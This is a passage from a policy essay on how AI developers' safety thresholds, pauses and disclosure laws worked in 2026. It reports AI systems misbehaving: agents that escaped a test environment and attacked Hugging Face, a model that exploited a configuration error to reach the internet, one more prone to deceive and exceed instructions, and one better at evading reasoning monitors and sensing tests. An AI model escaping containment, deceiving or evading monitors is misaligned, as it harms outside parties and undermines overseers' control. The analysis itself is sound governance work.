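Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI describes these goals as "no hard commitments", although Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. The threshold for automating AI research is the trigger that comes closest to a premise trigger, but the response to it is weak, because Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals on the roadmap if a model reaches it.

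Some of the roadmap's goals are also easier to meet than others. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and by April 2 Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and it doesn't improve security until the project succeeds.

Part of the old pledge survives in an appendix about competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes the appendix's requirement to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while Anthropic is ahead. The delay ends when the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or when it has used up its lead. If it has no significant lead, it doesn't have to delay at all. The paper imagines a future crisis in which Anthropic is two months ahead and loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day, so it tries the cheapest fixes first.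 If proper safeguards took six months to build, the appendix would let development continue once the two-month lead ran out, with only a third of the work done.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and no company could meet the requirements of the higher levels by itself.

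Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He had expected voluntary promises to reduce risk mainly by leading to regulation, and he thought the political will to slow AI had fallen well short of what he and others had hoped for. He also thought the old policy created bad incentives, because the people who decided whether a model had crossed a threshold knew that saying yes could badly hurt the company.

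Critics replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. They argued that a pause would really depend on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea at the time. One critic recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically.

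Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revision, but the critics make the stronger case about the pledge's value, because its wording was strongest when no model was near the levels that would have required a long pause. The old policy relied on rivals and governments following its lead, and it named no indicator that would show this assumption was failing. Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would withdraw the pledge if no major government required similar safeguards by the end of 2025. The revision would then have been a planned response to a known trigger, and fewer people would have mistaken the pledge for unconditional.

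### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels for each kind of dangerous ability. A model at "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI described this as a precaution in the model's system card, the safety document published with it.

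On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. By September 1, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 3, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of approved testers can use the model's full abilities.

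Both steps followed the written policy, which requires safeguards at Critical but does not forbid release. OpenAI had about seven months between its first High model and its first Critical one, but less than four weeks between saying that Astra might be Critical and confirming it. A company that waited for the later warning to start on its safeguards would have had very little time.

In July, between the High and Critical designations, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The High designation had come five months earlier, which should have been early enough, but the safeguards attached to it were too narrow. They seem to have been aimed mainly at customers who might misuse a model, while the danger came from OpenAI's own agents during testing. OpenAI conceded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)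 that it should not have relied on isolated environments alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors its frontier models in most internal settings as well as external ones.

### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two separate reasons for the company's new caution, the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, so the written threshold can only partly explain it.

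A second incident led to a broader pause. On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not disclose this until October 23. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

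Days after the September incident, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The Preparedness Framework bases its thresholds on a model's capabilities, so the decision seems to have rested on the company's judgment about how the model tends to behave. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one making it.

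| Date | What set off the response | Written threshold? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might help novices make weapons | Yes | Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High in cybersecurity | Yes | OpenAI adds safeguards and releases it |
| August 2026 | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Yes | OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra |
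| August 2026 | Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Partly | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| September 2026 | Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Yes | OpenAI releases it with limits |
| September 2026 | A model gets internet access during training | No | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra does badly on alignment tests | Apparently not | OpenAI cancels the release |
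| November 2026 | Anthropic wants better security and alignment | No | Anthropic delays training its next model |

When AI companies reached their written thresholds, they mostly added safeguards and kept working. The longest interruptions came from incidents or executives' judgment. An if-then commitment requires a delay only if the safeguards aren't ready, so a trigger that was reached without a pause may still have worked as intended. But the thresholds covered dangerous abilities, while the events that stopped training were failures of containment.

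Companies could write triggers for those failures too. A developer might promise to stop training a model if, acting as an agent, it reaches an outside network without permission, and to resume only after an independent evaluator confirms the repair. Both the July and September incidents would have met this condition. The rule would also settle in advance who decides when a pause ends, a decision OpenAI made for itself.

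### Thresholds that move

A company has the strongest reason to loosen a threshold just as a model approaches it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework in August, when Astra was close to the highest level. The evidence so far points toward stricter rules, although the timing invites suspicion. OpenAI still applied the Critical threshold to Astra two weeks later, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs.

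Anthropic's revision is harder to defend on this test. It removed the policy's most burdensome response, and Anthropic's explanation was that the higher levels were too hard to meet alone. That explanation concerns how hard the response was to carry out as well as how good the thresholds were.

People can also move a threshold without rewriting it, by getting used to what once alarmed them. This concern led to the 2025 proposal for retroactive if-then commitments. A stronger example than the proposal's own came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked an outside company on their own initiative. Almost anyone writing triggers in 2020 would have included such an attack. OpenAI paused some training in response, but resumed when it was satisfied with its own repairs. Under the proposal, the pause would have lasted until AI safety researchers agreed on precautions and companies had put them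 in place.

Defenders of revision say that the early thresholds were poorly chosen. Nobody had written such policies before 2023, and their writers had to guess which abilities would appear first and whether tests could detect them. Anthropic found that its tests left a wide range of results inconclusive. They argue that a company that kept a bad threshold just to look consistent would waste effort on the wrong danger, and might pause work on a harmless model without noticing that another was harmful.

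This reply justifies changing thresholds only for models that aren't already close to reaching them. Companies could keep the old threshold for models already in training, apply the new one to later models, and report each model's results under both thresholds for a year. These rules would barely hinder a revision based on better science, since its timing would matter little.

A threshold also stops being useful once models have passed it. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is again Critical in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has no higher level to test for. The next model can't trigger a new response under the framework, no matter how much better it is at hacking. Outside evidence on how much GPT-6.2 had improved was mixed. The UK AI Security Institute placed it at the frontier for cyber abilities, while tests by the security company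 Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, OpenAI has started preparing for Critical before any model reaches it, which is how a buffer should work.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that it rated High for "AI self-improvement", its threshold for models that can do AI research. The tests included finding the cause of failed experiments at OpenAI and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. This trigger is more relevant than the cyber ones to whether AI progress will stall. OpenAI responded with more monitoring, alignment checks and tighter containment. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had reached the threshold, but did not think the measures would be enough when they mattered most.

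### Calls for shared triggers

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to go further than separate company policies by supporting an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their letter with 1,386 signatories, warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

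Companies and governments lacked the means to act on a trigger, and the letter asked for those means without proposing a trigger itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the *AI 2027* team's organization, defines pacing as controlling *when* anyone in a given country, or in the world, develops AI above a specified level of capability. By that definition, pacing needs both a shared capability trigger and a way to enforce it.

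Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

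Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles, including mandatory risk assessment and testing. As described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), two of the principles are close to legal if-then commitments. If a model reaches a given level of ability and its safety or security falls short of the standard for that level, the authorities could block its training or deployment. If a new model is a large advance, its developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait.

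Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this waiting period on its own models. The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI research is going. Suppose each new model is built with the help of the last one, and research stops during the wait.

| Time to develop the next model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
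| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year however fast research becomes, and nobody has to detect the acceleration first. This makes it an attractive response when the claim that progress will stall is failing. A 14-day wait would slow research little at today's speeds but would allow up to 26 generations a year. The table overstates how much either wait would slow research, because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. Someone also has to decide which models are a large enough advance to count, and a developer could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements.

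On the same day as Amodei's sequel, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared thresholds of their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability levels. They complain that OpenAI makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. To measure capability, they favor *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model splits a text into N pieces and gives the pieces that actually occur probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

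perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to saturate, but it is difficult to compare between companies. If another developer's model splits the same text into half as many pieces and predicts the whole text equally well, its perplexity is 64. Measuring per character would remove this problem, but the result would still depend on which text the companies used.

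InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports other weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, a major source of recent progress. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values because those values come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. Amodei's outline at least gives governments the power to stop a model, but neither company has published the level that should set off its trigger.

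The proposals pleased few people outside the companies. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposal met with a "chilly reception". Some critics think he asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would determine this, or why it would then stop. The promise has the form of an if-then commitment but doesn't specify what observation would trigger it.

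### Where the pauses stood in December 2026

OpenAI had ended its pauses by December. It resumed training on October 1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after news of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It has also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, although OpenAI still judges its own safety cases.

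OpenAI's practice with its new model differs from its proposal. Altman and Brockman want the first shared threshold to depend on *monitorability*, how reliably people can detect bad behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz interprets the results to mean that monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A shared standard would need to define how large a decline in monitorability is too large.

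Anthropic's delay was still in force. For its next model, the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January 2027, and it will postpone the start again if it judges that security and alignment have not improved enough. Smaller research runs continue. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks of delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

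These interruptions are short compared with the pace of progress. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks. The two companies also slowed down at different times, so each lost progress relative to the other. If they had agreed on a trigger and stopped at the same time, they could have had the same time for safety work without either falling behind.

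Employees of both companies are discussing longer-lasting measures, including keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who know about these discussions. They said that unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control in internal tests. Keeping a model internal would avoid misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a company's own tests. It would also leave the public with less evidence of what the best models can do, unless companies are required to disclose it.

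## Laws and proposals that make companies disclose warning signs

A *transparency trigger* is a fact, such as a model's training compute or an incident, that requires a developer to disclose information. Many other triggers depend on disclosure because the developer often has the evidence that would activate them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed disclosure rules for developers of the most capable models, and several groups have proposed extending such rules to the automation of AI research.

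### Why both sides can accept disclosure

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team wrote in Asterisk that transparency is "broadly beneficial in a variety of worldviews". They want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, methods of control and safety incidents. Disclosure may be the only warning outsiders get if AI progress is fast. If progress is slow, it takes some staff time at companies, but people still learn how AI systems fail.

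A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Let f be the chance that a defeater fails and q the chance of catastrophe if it does. Disclosure raises the chance that people notice the failure in time by d, and their response then removes a share r of the risk. If a catastrophe would do damage L and reporting costs C, disclosure is worth requiring when:

f × q × d × r × L > C

The first skeptic in the opening section put f at 5% and q at 20%. If d is 10 percentage points, r is one half and L is $1 trillion, she should expect disclosure to save $500 million, far more than the $100 million it would cost if ten developers each spent $10 million on reporting. The second skeptic, who put q at 1%, should expect it to save $25 million and would need some other reason to support it. If nobody responds to what companies disclose, r is zero and disclosure does not reduce risk.

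### Trade secrets, burden and misleading data

Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Toner and colleagues accept that details of how a company uses AI in its research could affect its competitive position. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, that leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts. They think the public interest in knowing about a particular company's automation outweighs the company's commercial concerns, though some breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack should stay secret. Redaction is the usual compromise, but it can remove the most useful information, as METR found with Anthropic's internal data.

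The paperwork is a small burden for a company with billions in revenue. A more serious concern is that mandates could reduce what companies share voluntarily. Some guests at the CSET workshop who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could give lawyers more say over what their companies share, and that a fixed list of metrics could go out of date. But informal sharing depends on goodwill, which may be weakest when a company has something alarming to report.

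Disclosed data can also mislead. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban doesn't cover research productivity as such, so a company could probably exaggerate how much of its research AI does without breaking this rule. A company can also be honestly mistaken about how much AI speeds up its work. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* recounts that METR's first randomized trial, in 2025, found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. A later trial suggested a speedup but had methodological problems. Clear definitions and outside checks are therefore as important as the amount of data.

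### Three state laws and the EU's duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

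Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading control, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

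New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Those rules could help the law keep up with the technology.

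Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. These rules partly address the worry about misleading data, but the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework and the law, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

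The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can hear about a model before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for those reports of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

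| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European Commission's AI Office |
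| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The information on New York's penalties comes from BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this rule for New York.

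For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about ten minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information that month. It can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

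### A developer that falls under only some of the rules

A hypothetical San Francisco company has revenue of $300 million in 2026. It uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, or 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total. In March 2027, it releases the model in Europe, California and Illinois, but not in New York.

The EU's full duties apply because the model passed the European threshold early in pretraining. In California, the company is a frontier developer only because reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, and its revenue is too low for it to be a large frontier developer. It must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois imposes similar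 basic duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and New York's law doesn't apply.

California's penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so the state can't use it to fine this company for hiding an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap in the version the state senate passed.

If the company's revenue reached $2 billion in 2027, it would not count as a large developer until January 2028, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold protects start-ups from paperwork, but a model can be dangerous regardless of how much its developer earned the year before.

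### An attack that the state laws might miss

Fist and colleagues conclude that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because of how the laws define a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it reaches the scale in the legal definition of such a risk.

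Another category comes closer to covering the Hugging Face attack. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator might argue that the attack qualified, but a developer that wanted to stay silent could easily argue that it didn't. An agent breaking into another company's computers is a warning sign, so it should be reportable even if nobody gets hurt.

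The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI learned on July 20 that they were probably responsible. If the laws had covered the attack, a report would not have been due until July 23 under a 72-hour rule or August 4 under California's. Better monitoring could have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

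### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could catch problems that a company would rather not report. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment.

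### The missing data on automated research

The laws mainly cover catastrophic risks and serious incidents. Toner and colleagues point out that such measures reveal little about how far companies have automated AI research. A company where AI took over half of the research within six months could comply with all three state laws without telling the public. California's confidential summaries might include the change if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk, but few officials would see them.

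An employee might not be able to raise the alarm safely either. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary research engineer who noticed a sudden acceleration might not qualify. Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and automating research quickly is legal.

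Toner and colleagues describe several options for disclosure but don't choose among them. Disclosure could be voluntary or mandatory, and companies could report to the public or only to the government. A two-tier system would give officials detailed, sensitive data and the public more general data. Governments could also ask for information informally or invite companies to testify, which would make it easier to change the questions as understanding improves.

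The US government already has some legal tools for making companies disclose warning signs. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to privately collect information about advanced AI development. Fist and colleagues note that the government proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it.

Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would go further than the state laws on internal models. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

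The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to a premise trigger. It would require reports about an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. That condition could make the trigger very narrow. A model that did most of a company's research on employees' instructions might not count, although that would be strong evidence against the claim of slow progress. Both bills were still pending when Fist and colleagues wrote in August.

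### The Institute for Progress's 23 measures

Fist and colleagues wrote their report in response to the July letter in which AI company employees called for the ability to pace automated research. They make 23 recommendations, which they chose using five criteria. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, or speed it up;
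- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

Only two of the 23 recommendations are mainly about disclosure. Six would develop technology to verify how others use AI, and seven would extend the US lead through measures such as chip controls and more electricity. Others would strengthen the government's ability to interpret what it learns. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. They also want CAISI to place staff inside leading companies.

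They ask companies to publish most of the CSET workshop's indicators, along with data such as how each company divides its computing power between training, experiments and customers. But they oppose a law requiring companies to publish these metrics. They want Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

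Voluntary publication fits poorly with their fourth criterion, because a company that publishes its automation data helps rivals, who can read the data and publish nothing in return. A mandate would require all of them to publish. The best argument against a mandate is that nobody yet knows which metrics will matter in two years, but a law could let an agency update the list of required metrics every year.

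Fist and colleagues also suggest an if-then policy for responding to alarming data. The government would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from those activities into safety research or new products for customers. Like Karnofsky, they see such thresholds as a possible compromise, but they leave the thresholds themselves to later analysis.

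### Cotra's proposals

Cotra, who now works at METR, wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies now usually announce scores when they release a model, but as Mogensen and Stockton explain, a company could keep its strongest models to itself and release products only slightly better than its rivals'. If the time horizon of its internal models doubled every four months, it could grow 2.8-fold while the company held back a model for six months. At the same rate, it would grow about 1.7-fold between reports published every three months. The public would also notice a missed report, which would itself be informative.

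Cotra considers productivity inside AI companies better evidence than benchmark scores. She proposes that companies report the share of pull requests (code changes that need review) that AI mostly wrote *and* mostly reviewed. Executives often say how much of their companies' code AI writes, but people may still review all of that code.

A company can't replace this measure with separate figures for how much AI writes and how much it reviews. If AI writes 80% of a company's pull requests and reviews 40%, the share with little human involvement at either stage could be from 20% to 40%. A rise in that share would show that people were giving up a check on AI's work, which bears on whether models stay controllable as well as on the pace of progress. The share could still mislead if companies split easy changes into many small requests, so an auditor should also look at how important the changes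 are.

Beyond code review, Cotra also wants to know how much authority over higher-level decisions companies give to AI. She would like them to run randomized trials when they introduce new AI tools to their own staff.

### Public or confidential?

Confidential reporting is most justified for details that could help an attacker. California's legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law because their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also be more candid if rivals won't see their answers. Central banks already collect confidential data from financial institutions to judge risks to the whole financial system, and an AI agency could do something similar with AI companies.

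Cotra sees the appeal of disclosing only to a government agency but prefers public disclosure, because the right indicators are still changing and she thinks interpreting them requires an open scientific debate. A small agency with few technical staff might interpret the evidence too slowly or fail to convince anyone else in time. She draws a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments would have struggled to justify their measures if nobody else had seen the key data.

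Alternatively, a third party could collect each company's figures and publish an industry average. Cotra doubts that this would keep companies anonymous, because there are so few leading ones. If only two companies took part, each could work out the other's figure. An average could also hide an acceleration at a single company, which is what most worries the *AI 2027* team.

The two approaches suit different kinds of information. If companies published the share of pull requests that AI both writes and reviews, attackers would learn almost nothing, and outside researchers could track it over time. A report on an unpatched security flaw should go first to officials who can help fix it. Those officials could publish a short notice at once and the details later. California will instead publish anonymized and aggregated information about incidents once a year from 2027, and Illinois from 2029.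 A report on an incident in early January 2027 could therefore take almost a year to reach the public, even in this limited form.

### What happens after a disclosure

Most of these rules and proposals say more about what companies must disclose than about what anyone must do next.

| Disclosure | Who sees it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (state laws) | The public | The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework |
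| Risk summary for a new model (state laws) | The public | No set response |
| Critical safety incident (state laws) | State officials | Officials review it and may pass it to other parts of government |
| Internal-use risk summary (California and Illinois) | State officials | No set response |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | The public, with redactions | No automatic response, though it may reveal violations that the state can fine |
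| Model notification and documents (EU) | European Commission | The Commission can evaluate the model, demand safeguards, or restrict or withdraw it |
| Regular internal scores and pull requests (Cotra) | The public | No set response |
| Automation metrics (Institute for Progress) | The public | A shift of resources if a future threshold is exceeded |

The EU's powers are the strongest in the table, but the Commission has to decide to use them. They also may not cover the most important models. Toner and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not apply to internal use outside the EU, where American companies do most of their automated research.

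The state laws can make a voluntary if-then commitment enforceable. If a large developer writes in its framework that it will stop training when a model passes a given test, but keeps training, California can fine it. The company can also remove the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This should stop companies from abandoning commitments quietly, but it also gives them a reason to promise very little in their frameworks.
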